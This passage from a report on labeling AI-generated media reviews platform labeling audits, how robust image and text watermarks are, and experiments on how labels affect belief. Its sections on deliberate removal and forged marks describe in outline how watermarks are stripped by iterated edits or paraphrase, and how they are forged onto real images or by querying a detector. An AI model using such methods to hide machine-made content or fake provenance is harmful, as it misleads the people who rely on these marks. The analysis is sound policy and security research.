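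Meta's label didn't distinguish wholly AI-generated pictures from photographs with a small AI edit. A photographer who made a minor adjustment in Adobe Photoshop could get the same label as someone who typed a prompt into an image generator. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes a widespread outcry from photographers and other creators. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* summarises Meta's own account, in which the company acknowledges that minor edits were triggering the label.

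In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" but kept labeling the same pictures. Since September 2024, if a file's marks show that AI only modified the content, Meta has put that information in a menu instead of labeling the post directly.

Putting the label for AI-modified content in a menu is fairer to photographers, but it can make deceptive edits harder to notice. A face swap in a genuine video is also a modification, and it can be much more deceptive than a picture generated entirely by AI. If the editing tool records the face swap as a modification, viewers may see no label unless they open the menu. To treat photographers fairly and still label deceptive edits visibly, Meta would need to know what the edit changed, not only that AI was involved.

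The problem also seems to have come back. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a short news summary, describes complaints in September 2026 that Instagram was labeling photographs because someone had removed the background in the design tool Canva, while some wholly AI-made pictures had no label. These user reports don't establish how common the errors were.

### Indicator's upload tests

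In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labeled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labeled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. The companies that responded didn't dispute the results.

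Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only one of the five that hadn't improved.

Much of the difference came from which marks each platform read. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised all the files from Google and OpenAI, which carried C2PA records, but none from Meta AI, which wrote only the IPTC field into ordinary metadata. Pinterest recognised the files from OpenAI and Meta but not those from Google. Both platforms scored 67%, which is what we would expect if each company's tools supplied about a third of the files.

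Instagram appeared to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, so it would have missed everything from Google and OpenAI. It labeled only some of the images from Meta's own generator. The device Indicator used for the upload also affected the results, possibly because phones and computers process files differently before sending them.

These tests were easy because nobody had tried to hide that the files were AI-generated, and the generators came from three of the companies most involved in labeling. A platform that labels a third of such files is likely to label a smaller share of videos that people have cropped, re-recorded or deliberately stripped of AI markers.

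### Ten generators on four platforms

On 21 September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* ran a smaller test with a wider range of generators. It asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools offered only one format. It posted the files from an empty account and looked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads.

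The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 (61%). Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The results by generator are more revealing:

| Generator | Marks found in the files | Uploads labeled | Platforms that missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials and SynthID | 7 of 7 | None |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 6 of 7 | YouTube |
| CapCut | Content Credentials, visible logo | 5 of 7 | X |
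| HappyHorse | China's AIGC metadata, visible logo | 3 of 4 | X |
| Meta AI | IPTC field | 2 of 3 | X |
| Runway | Content Credentials and SynthID | 2 of 3 | TikTok |
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 4 of 7 | TikTok, X |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, plus SynthID in the image | 4 of 7 | TikTok, YouTube |
| Luma | Visible logo only | 2 of 7 | Instagram, TikTok, X |
| Kling AI | China's AIGC metadata, visible logo | 1 of 7 | All four |

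Content Credentials didn't guarantee a label. YouTube recognised the videos from Gemini and CapCut but missed those from Grok and OpenAI, although all four contained signed records that an independent checker could read. YouTube's new detection system also missed the Grok and OpenAI videos, even though it is meant to catch videos like these, which show a photorealistic person on a street. The test used only one file per generator, so it can't establish an error rate.

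The researchers found no machine-readable mark in the Luma files, yet YouTube labeled the video and Instagram labeled the image. Both platforms probably used software that examined the picture itself, or at least recognised the logo.

Two generators, Kling AI and HappyHorse, added the hidden "AIGC" record that Chinese law requires to their videos, but platforms labeled only one of the seven Kling uploads. They labeled a larger share of the HappyHorse uploads, which carried the same kind of record, so something other than the record may have triggered those labels. The hidden record is therefore of limited use once a video leaves Chinese platforms, even though reading it should take very little work.

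The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and checked the marks again. Most of the original metadata was gone. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, which fits the expectation that watermarks outlast metadata. TikTok consistently added a new machine-readable mark, including a C2PA record, to files it had labeled. YouTube did so for some files. Files downloaded from Instagram and X mostly carried less information than the versions originally uploaded.

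### Deepfakes in recommended posts

The larger part of the study looked at real posts. At the end of August 2026, the researchers opened new accounts and collected posts through the four platforms' normal recommendations and searches. They used 15 keywords linked to public risks, such as "war", "trump", "storm" and "migrants", and five about AI itself, such as "deepfake". After they removed duplicates, older posts and posts with several images, 10,722 posts remained.

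The researchers drew a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, of which 100 came from risk keywords and 25 from AI keywords. Three of the researchers judged which posts were AI-generated or otherwise synthetic, and which met the European Commission's four criteria for a deepfake. They took the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience who watches a video once at normal speed, so a clip could count as a deepfake even if a careful viewer would have noticed the errors.

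The risk keywords led to 43 deepfakes, and 14 of them (33%) carried a platform label. This is the best available estimate of coverage where labeling matters most. Not all of the unlabeled deepfakes were obscure. Among deepfakes in the whole sample with visible view counts, the median was 160,000 views and the average was 8 million. The sample included fabricated war footage, fake politicians and compilation videos with a few synthetic scenes hidden among real ones.

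Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found through AI keywords. Someone who writes "madewithai" in a caption has little reason to remove the marks or avoid declaring that the post is AI-generated. Platforms therefore mostly succeed in labeling posts by people who aren't trying to fool anyone.

Logos and written notices in the pictures identified few additional posts as AI-generated. Of 141 posts with AI-generated or 3D-rendered content, 31 had such a notice, and 14 of those had only the small Gemini symbol in a corner. Most of the 31 already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption.

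The 33% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 43 deepfakes. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%, and the numbers for individual platforms are too small to rank them. Classifying the posts was also difficult. For most of the sample, two researchers rated each post independently. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether it was a deepfake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was lower, at 0.55, for whether a post realistically imitated a genuine recording. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

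The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts in which the researchers had found no clear signs. The true label coverage could be higher than measured, because platforms can label a flawless fake if its metadata is intact, or lower, because skilled deceivers remove the metadata before posting.

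The study also leaves out content that the platforms had already deleted or made harder to find. A platform that removes many deepfakes could therefore look worse than it is, because the study checks labels only on those that remain. But when the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes in the sample had disappeared, one on Instagram and three on TikTok.

Across all 10,722 posts, AI labels appeared on 34% of those from Instagram, 21% from TikTok, 12% from YouTube and 5% from X. These figures don't measure how much AI-generated content each platform labels, because nobody knows how many of the posts were made with AI. Because of where the platforms placed the labels, viewers could see them directly on every labeled post from TikTok and X, but on 82% from YouTube and only 60% from Instagram.

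### Instagram's jump from 14% to 82%

Instagram labeled 14% of test uploads in March 2026, the lowest share of any platform tested, and 82% in September, the highest. The increase is probably not due to chance. The September sample had only 17 uploads, 14 of them labeled, but the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 59% to 94%, well above the March figure.

The choice of tools probably explains only part of the difference between the two tests. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the September test added seven other generators. But Instagram labeled all five of the September files that came from the original three companies. Four of these had C2PA records from Google or OpenAI, the kind Instagram apparently ignored in March. The simplest explanation is that Meta had since updated Instagram to read these records, or had added a detection system that didn't need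 them.

The reports of mislabeled Canva edits, which appeared in early September, fit this explanation. A system that had just become more sensitive would catch more AI content but also produce more false positives. This explanation is an inference that Meta hasn't confirmed.

Other differences between the tests probably exaggerate the improvement. Indicator found that the uploading device mattered, while the September researchers used a single account and standard settings. They uploaded everything on one day, so a temporary fault or change could have affected many of the posts. The two tests may also have counted labels differently. Six of Instagram's 14 labels in September appear to have been visible only in the post description. Without them, its score would fall from 82% to 47% (8 of 17), which is still a large improvement on March.

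### Whether coverage is rising

A year earlier, in June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics had examined real posts from the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery. *Drowning in AI Slop* summarises AI Forensics' follow-up study, from August 2025, of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content.

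| Period | Study | What the researchers examined | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Forensics | AI content in search results | About half on TikTok, 3 of 13 posts on Instagram |
| August 2025 | AI Forensics | Posts by mass-producing AI accounts on TikTok | Fewer than half |
| October 2025 | Indicator | Uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| March 2026 | Indicator | Uploads to the same five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
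| August 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop* | Deepfakes found through risk keywords on four platforms | 33% |
| September 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop* | Uploads to four platforms | 61% |

Only Indicator's two tests are reasonably comparable with each other, and four of the five platforms did better in the second. The September uploads also suggest improvement. TikTok, for instance, labeled only the output of its own tool in October 2025 but recognized files from six other companies' generators a year later.

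The studies of real posts also suggest some improvement, but they are harder to compare. *Drowning in AI Slop* found a platform label or a visible AI notice on 58% of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in its sample of 500, while earlier audits had found labels on at most about half of AI posts. But a fifth of the sample was found through AI keywords, and labels were much more common on those posts. For AI content found through risk keywords, the rate was only 20% to 50%, depending on the platform. AI Forensics also counted AI hashtags in captions as labels, which the 2026 researchers didn't. An audit that repeated the June 2025 method would be far more useful than another comparison of studies that used different methods.

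Platforms now seem to rely much less on creators to label their own AI content. In August 2025, creators had labeled 30% of the TikTok posts that AI Forensics examined, while TikTok itself had labeled just 1%. A year later, creators had applied only 37% of the AI labels that researchers found on TikTok. The samples differ, but the shift is large enough to suggest a real change.

A platform can get better at detecting marked files and still label only a small share of deepfakes. Suppose half of all deepfakes reach a platform with their marks intact, and it labels 65% of those and no others. It would then label about 33% of all deepfakes. An upload test using marked files would give a result twice as high as a study of real posts. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how many files still have their marks at upload.

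### What platforms and creators gain or lose

Some studies find that AI labels reduce engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, but viewers may still skip labeled videos.

Meta's December rules try to deter creators from leaving AI-generated content undeclared by increasing the penalties. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the same limit on recommendations as on Instagram, plus restrictions on the whole profile or page for repeat offenders. Creators can recover their reach by adding the declaration or winning a review.

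How well this works depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a label reduces a video's views by 10%, while removal from recommendations reduces them by 80%. A creator who hides the use of AI then gets more views on average whenever the chance of detection is below one in eight. That threshold is higher if the creator can declare late and win back most of the views. The new rule should persuade many ordinary creators, whose files often still have their AI marks, but it will have less effect on people who know how to remove them.

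False labels often cause platforms more trouble than missing ones. Photographers whose pictures are wrongly labeled notice the error and complain, as some did to Meta in 2024. People who believe an unlabeled deepfake usually don't know there is anything to complain about, so a platform that responds mainly to complaints will tend to label too little.

Prominent warnings on all AI content could also make the platforms' own AI tools and feeds less attractive. Google, Meta, TikTok and X all want people to use their generators, and cheap AI videos help fill the feeds that earn advertising money. In the June 2025 study, accounts that specialised in automated AI content had posted over 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results.

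On the other hand, a company knows for certain when its own tool made a file. In September 2026, each of the four platforms labeled every test file from its own company's generator, a clear improvement on Indicator's first test. These labels can also serve as advertising. X's label reads "Made with Grok Imagine", and a label that TikTok puts on videos made with CapCut, its sister app, includes the words "try this template" and links to the template.

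### The companies' explanation

The companies say labeling is difficult and unfinished. Meta says on its help page that not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it, and Instagram admitted in December that its systems would sometimes be wrong. TikTok says in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) that reuploading and editing on other services can remove labels before a video reaches TikTok.

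Brendan Quinn, the managing director of IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, was more open to the idea that the technical obstacles are real. She wanted companies to name them so that others could help, rather than use complexity as an excuse.

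Both sides have a point, but about different files. Once someone has removed the marks, a platform has to guess, and more aggressive guessing would bring back the problem that photographers had in 2024. But excluding Luma, the September test included 52 uploads with intact machine-readable marks that free public tools could find, and the platforms labeled 34 of them. It is hard to blame evasion or the limits of detection for the 18 they left unlabeled.

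TikTok adds an invisible watermark to content from its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials, so that it can still identify them if their metadata is lost. The watermark may help TikTok recognise a video that someone downloads, edits and reposts there, but Instagram and YouTube can't use it because only TikTok can read it.

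## How marks are lost, removed, forged or never added

An AI-generated video can arrive on a platform without a readable mark because an app dropped the mark when saving the file, because someone removed it, or because the generator never added one. A genuine photograph can also carry a forged mark. Each problem needs its own remedy. For instance, better file handling keeps apps from dropping marks, but it doesn't help if the generator never added one.

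### Loss in ordinary use

A visible label survives a screenshot if it is in the frame, but cropping is a bigger risk. China's standard puts labels on images at an edge or corner, so someone who trims an image to improve the composition can cut off the whole label. If a video is labeled only in its first two seconds, a clip taken from a later part has no label.

Metadata is more fragile, because it can be lost when someone takes a screenshot or re-saves a file. This is mostly an engineering problem, since compression itself doesn't damage metadata, and editing programs and platforms could copy it into each new file. When they don't, a stored copy can help.

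Watermarks in images survive editing much better. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the version of Google's watermark that partner companies can use. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, including to colour, quality and shape. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, it found 99.98% of the marked ones, while the best rival method found 90.6%. When the changes were applied at their harshest settings, the figures were 99.7% and 83.4%.

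These are Google's own results, and they don't show what happens to a picture as it passes from person to person. *PREEMPT* (2026) criticises robustness tests for mostly applying one edit to each picture, when people usually edit a picture, save it and edit it again.

AI editing tools are a newer risk, because they may redraw the whole image instead of adjusting the existing pixels, even when a user only asks to brighten it or remove a blemish. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) treats the resulting damage to watermarks as a separate problem from deliberate removal, because the user only wants a nicer picture. EU rules don't require a mark for minor colour correction, so an AI-made image could lose its original watermark in such an edit without anyone being required to add a new one.

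Watermarks in text depend on the exact words, so they survive a screenshot if someone later copies out the words correctly, but rewording damages them. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's text watermark fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. *VOW* (2026) found more resilience in a test of six research schemes. Detectors for four of them still found more than 85% of the longer marked texts after software replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms.

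The research schemes may survive better partly because they interfere more with the writing. At its default strength, the watermark in *VOW* raised the text's perplexity from 5.1 to 6.7. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a higher value usually means less natural prose. A company that wants its chatbot to write well therefore has a reason to choose a weaker watermark.

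Rewriting whole passages does more damage. In *VOW*, no watermarking scheme remained reliably detectable after a current commercial model paraphrased the text, and the paper's own watermark was found less than 10% of the time. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) found that one rewrite by a chatbot cut detection below 30% for every text watermark it tested. This can happen even when no one is trying to hide anything. For example, a student might ask one chatbot for a summary and another to make it sound friendlier.

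Results conflict on how well Google's SynthID-Text watermark survives paraphrasing. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite an earlier comparison in which moderate paraphrasing reduced the detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that the most effective paraphrasing method tested removed the mark in only 14% of cases, and translation in 2–3%. The difference probably depends on how thoroughly the software rewrote the text and how strict the detector was. Anthropic, whose watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, does list translation as a possible cause of loss.

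Tamim and Khan also ran their own test, in which paraphrasing removed almost every mark the detectors had found. The test deserves little weight because the detectors had missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, and the result for SynthID-Text was based on only six detected texts.

| Mark | Screenshot | Compression | Editing | Translation or paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
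| Visible label | Survives if it is in the frame | Survives, though small letters may blur | Cropping can remove it | Lost if the new text leaves it out |
| Metadata | Lost | Survives if the software copies it | Survives if the software copies it | Plain text has none |
| SynthID image watermark | Should usually survive | Over 99.9% detected in Google's test | Over 99.9% detected after ordinary changes, but AI editing may damage it | Not applicable |
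| Text watermark | Survives if someone copies the words exactly | Unaffected | From 17% to over 85% detected after word changes, depending on the scheme | Results range from almost total loss to removal in a few percent of cases |

A different kind of text watermark might survive rewriting. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) puts the signal in the meaning of sentences instead of in individual words. Software can represent a sentence as a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A secret key sets a direction in the space of these lists. The model drafts 64 versions of each new sentence and keeps the one that moves the sum of the text's lists furthest in that direction. To check a text, the detector adds up the lists for its sentences and measures how strongly the total points in the secret direction.

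A paraphrase usually keeps the meaning, so it also keeps much of the signal. Reordering the sentences has no effect because the total stays the same. Across intact texts and four kinds of paraphrase, the two versions of the method detected 88% to 90% of marked texts on average and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. The best older methods detected 78% to 82%. But Gumma and colleagues used small models and 500 news articles, and drafting 64 versions of every sentence would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users.

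### Deliberate removal

Removing metadata takes no skill, and cropping out a visible label takes very little. Removing an invisible watermark from an image takes more effort, but Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, and Google instead tries to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as it can. ocpl notes that some attacks can destroy an invisible watermark without visibly changing the picture.

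Attackers also gain an advantage over time. Google can update its detector when someone finds a new attack, but it can't strengthen the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded. It had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

Better engineering may not be enough to solve this. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under two assumptions no watermark can be *strong*. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content much worse. Their assumptions are:

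- The attacker can tell whether a changed output is still as good an answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to almost any other good answer without getting stuck near the first one.

An attacker can remove a watermark from an essay by making one small change after another and rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the essay is close to a random pick from all the good essays on the topic. Only a small share of those can count as marked, because the detector must rarely flag unmarked work. If that share is 1%, the chance that the changed essay still counts as marked is also about 1%. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or to know which watermark the company uses.

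The proof requires only that the new essay deserve the same grade as the old one, not that it mean the same thing, which makes the task easier than paraphrasing. This suits a student who needs any good essay, but it is less useful to a forger whose fake video of a minister must have her face, her voice and a particular promise. The forger still has a lot of freedom, since millions of slightly different videos would serve equally well. A watermark can't be added at all unless more than one output would be acceptable.

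The first assumption looks more plausible now than it did in 2023, because a model that can write a good essay can usually judge one too. The second is harder to check. We don't know how easily a series of small changes can turn one good essay on a topic into any other, let alone one good video into another, and removing a watermark this way could take a great many changes. The theorem shows that removal is feasible in principle, but not that it takes little effort for every watermark.

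Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, too low to tell marked text from ordinary writing with any confidence. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. The same approach removed two image watermarks.

A removable watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark *weak* if it resists only certain kinds of change, such as light editing, and they expect weak watermarks to make cheating and misinformation less convenient. If 1,000 students hand in AI-written essays and 900 leave the text unchanged, a detector that finds 80% of unaltered texts would catch 720 students, even if the other 100 all escaped. But a clean result would be poor evidence that a student hadn't used AI if that student had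 a strong reason to hide it and knew how.

### Forged marks

Removing a watermark makes AI content look unmarked, while forging one makes content look as if a particular company's AI had produced it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes two kinds of forgery. An attacker can copy a company's watermark onto an existing picture, such as a real photograph, or generate a new picture that carries the watermark.

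Forged marks can do serious harm. A government could put an AI mark on genuine footage of police violence and cite the detector's result as proof that it is fake. This would increase the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake, because the lie would appear to have technical support. Someone could also generate an illegal image with an unmarked model and add a well-known company's mark to make it look like that company's product.

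*WMCopier* (Dong and Shuai, 2025) described a method for putting forged watermarks on unmarked images without any knowledge of how the watermarks work. The forgeries fooled several systems, including a commercial one from Amazon. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), a single marked image can be enough for some forgeries.

Forgeries are hard to detect because a damaged genuine mark can also look suspicious. *Reject and Report* tested an existing check and found that it flagged only 20% to 24% of one kind of forgery, but 97% to 98% of genuinely marked images that had only been blurred. The paper proposes a better check, but tests it on watermarks that a generator adds while making the picture. SynthID adds its pattern to the finished picture, so the results may not apply to it.

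Gowal and colleagues suggest combining the watermark with a fingerprint, a stored description of each picture the company generates. A file would count as the company's output only if it had the right watermark and matched a stored fingerprint. A real photograph with a forged watermark would normally fail the second test. But the company has to store fingerprints for billions of pictures, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows. If it deletes old fingerprints to save space, it loses this protection for old pictures.

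Attackers can use a detector to forge text watermarks. In *VOW*, researchers who could freely query a detector about individual word choices produced texts that passed as marked in all 1,000 attempts for two watermarking schemes and in 902 of 1,000 for a third. This is a good argument for restricting what text detectors reveal, although doing so leaves ordinary readers without a tool for checking text. A detector that gives one verdict on a whole passage and limits the number of queries is much harder to exploit.

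Signed records are harder to forge than watermarks, but they can be misleading. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines AI-generated images that contain a watermark and also a validly signed record that contradicts it by describing the image as edited by a human. The simplest remedy is for checking tools to read both marks and warn the user when they disagree.

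### Generators that never mark

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) is the best survey of how many image generators mark their output, but it is out of date. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used systems more than a year before the EU duty began. They asked each system for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and a picture of a PhD student, then checked the files and the documentation for evidence of marking.

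Researchers found machine-readable marks for 19 of 50 systems (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images. Metadata was the most common method, used by 12 systems. Nine systems put a visible label on their images, but five of these let users avoid it, for example by paying. That left four systems (8%) with a label that users couldn't switch off.

| Type of system | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
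|---|---|
| Companies that use their own model | 8 of 10 |
| Apps that connect to another company's model | 6 of 15 |
| Systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that offer a model under their own brand without naming its maker | 3 of 15 |

A large developer may mark its own output while dozens of small apps use the same model without adding a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many systems built on the best-known open models lacked those models' watermark. Small apps are also harder for European regulators to reach. Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country.

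The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), another check from before the EU duty, covered seven large AI companies in July 2025. It found that only Google marked text, while Google, Meta and OpenAI marked images. In November, the institute recorded that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was still looking at alternatives, partly because it feared the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers.

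The largest companies have improved since then. In September 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* found machine-readable marks in files from nine of the ten generators in its upload test. But the test used well-known tools, which were already the most likely to mark their output in 2025. The EU's grace period ended on 2 December, so it would be worth repeating the 50-system survey now to see whether the small apps have improved too.

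### The test of thirteen companies' detectors

A company can also mark its files without giving the public a way to read the marks. When Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies in August 2026, they found public ones for only six. Only one of the six recognised every test image from its own generator. The 13 companies included Google, OpenAI, Mistral, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, the music generator Suno, and TikTok. Indicator and WITNESS left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

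Across the 243 tests, a detector failed if it missed even one image, so the result doesn't show that the other five detectors were useless.

The test also came early. Indicator published it on 12 August, when companies with older systems still had until December to meet the EU's duty, although California's law already applied to all 13. EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's news service, noted that Meta and TikTok had both introduced detectors in recent months. A second test in early 2027 would measure compliance more fairly.

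### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. A person who does this controls the software that chooses each word, so they can leave out the watermarking step. Claude's users can't turn off its watermark because Anthropic controls that software.

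There is also no company running the model for its users, so nobody keeps logs of what it produced or has to offer a detector, and a regulator has no service to suspend. The developer can't recall copies that people have already saved. The EU's marking duty falls on whoever turns the model into a complete system, but it can be unclear who that is on Hugging Face. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the site may supply the page where people type requests while someone else controls the model.

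*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) proposes building the watermark into a language model's weights. It changes the model's last layer, which scores each possible next word, so that it slightly favours certain words depending on the context. The model then produces marked text without any extra software. The detector compares how likely a text is under the changed model and under the original.

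*Quantization*, which makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely, barely affected the mark. Detectors also found the mark in 91% of paraphrased texts from one model and 79% from another, while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts. These results are strong compared with the paraphrasing tests above, although a more capable paraphraser might damage the mark more.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples, is a bigger threat to watermarks. People often fine-tune a model to adapt it to their needs, and this can weaken its watermark unintentionally. After Bakshi and colleagues trained a watermarked model to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all the news text it wrote but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The detection rate for answers was 71% with one older method, and 30% and 9% with two others.

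*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline in detection for its own method, from 70% after 300 training steps to 37% after 1,500, even with a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) also concludes that current marks in open models don't last. Fine-tuning removed them, while compressing a model damaged them much less.

OpenStamp also doesn't work for models that are already public, because it depends on keeping the original last layer secret. Anyone who had both versions of the layer could work out the change and undo it. The method might protect future releases, but people who want unmarked text can keep using an older model that is good enough for them.

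Duties on hosting sites, like the one California will impose from January 2027, could do more in the short term, because most casual users get their models from a few popular sites. A site could generate a few test images with each popular model and check them for marks, much as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. However, the California law doesn't cover text, and people can still share models through foreign sites or pass copies directly.

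Bans like China's on services that remove marks address a narrower problem. ocpl describes Chinese regulators acting against such services, though the tools remained easy to find. A ban can push the most obvious sellers off large shopping sites and make removal less convenient for people who don't know where else to look.

A ban on tools that remove marks can't sensibly cover the many ordinary products that do so as a side effect, such as screenshot functions, translation software and chatbots that rewrite text, because they have legitimate uses. A badly written ban could also apply to researchers, who have to try to remove and forge watermarks to test them. Lawmakers should therefore target services that advertise removal to the public and exempt security testing. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not affect someone using an open model that never added a mark.

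## How labels change what people believe, trust and share

A displayed label does little good unless people notice it and draw the right conclusion. Researchers test this mostly with online survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to see the same post with or without a label and then compare their answers. They usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD). If a label lowers belief in a claim by 0.14 SD, the average person who saw it believes the claim about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that saw no label. Many of the effects below are about that small.

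### Whether people notice and understand labels

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under the picture in a social media post. Some respondents said they had missed it at first glance, even though they saw only one post. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 people from the US and the EU. Many of them had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

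Wording affects what people conclude from a label. Epstein and colleagues compared possible terms in 2023. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that participants correctly connected "AI generated" with AI-made content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026) add that "AI-generated" had fairly neutral associations in the United States, Mexico and Brazil. A museum that labeled a harmless historical re-enactment a "deepfake", the EU's legal term, would therefore seem to be saying that it meant to mislead visitors.

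A label's design also affects how people respond to it. In 2025 Gamage and colleagues tested ten labels that differed in tone, colours and icons, position and level of detail. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that all ten convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but that people trusted some designs more than others. Fussell (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 participants AI-generated images with three levels of label detail. More detailed labels seemed more transparent and didn't reduce engagement. The subject of the picture had more influence than the level of detail, and people trusted and engaged more with images when little was at stake.

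People can also doubt a labeling system that works perfectly. In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of participants in a group that saw only correctly labeled images said they had noticed AI-generated images without a label, though the question may have prompted that answer. Still, 76% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and 14% were against.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

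A label can describe how an image was made or warn that the image may be misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

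| What the label said | Experiment | Change in belief compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October | −0.14 SD |
| False | October | −0.23 SD |
| Manipulated | October | −0.27 SD |
| Altered, and could mislead | December | −0.28 SD |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | December | −0.34 SD |

All the labels reduced belief, but the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was small enough to be due to chance. A label combining the two kinds of message had a strong effect, although neither message increased the other's effect.

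The plain "AI-generated" label, however, had no statistically significant effect on people's willingness to share (−0.04 SD in October and −0.07 SD in December). The other three labels in the October experiment did reduce it. People can doubt a picture and still share it because it is funny or suits their politics. That doesn't matter if a label is only meant to inform, but a government that wants to slow the spread of fakes needs something stronger than the plain label.

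Pawelczyk and colleagues found almost no difference between labeling posts "AI-generated" and labeling them "Misleading". In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 SD, and the "Misleading" label reduced it by 0.28 SD. But the "Misleading" label came with text stating that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment compared an AI disclosure alone with a disclosure plus a warning. Adding the warning had no measurable further effect on belief.

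Harm labels are also harder to apply, which surveys don't measure. A platform can add an "AI-generated" label automatically when it finds a mark in the file, but someone has to check what a post claims before labeling it "misleading". This is slower and much more likely to start a political argument.

### Deepfakes that still influence warned viewers

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a video after learning that it is fake. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different face. Before the video, they got no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this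 video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
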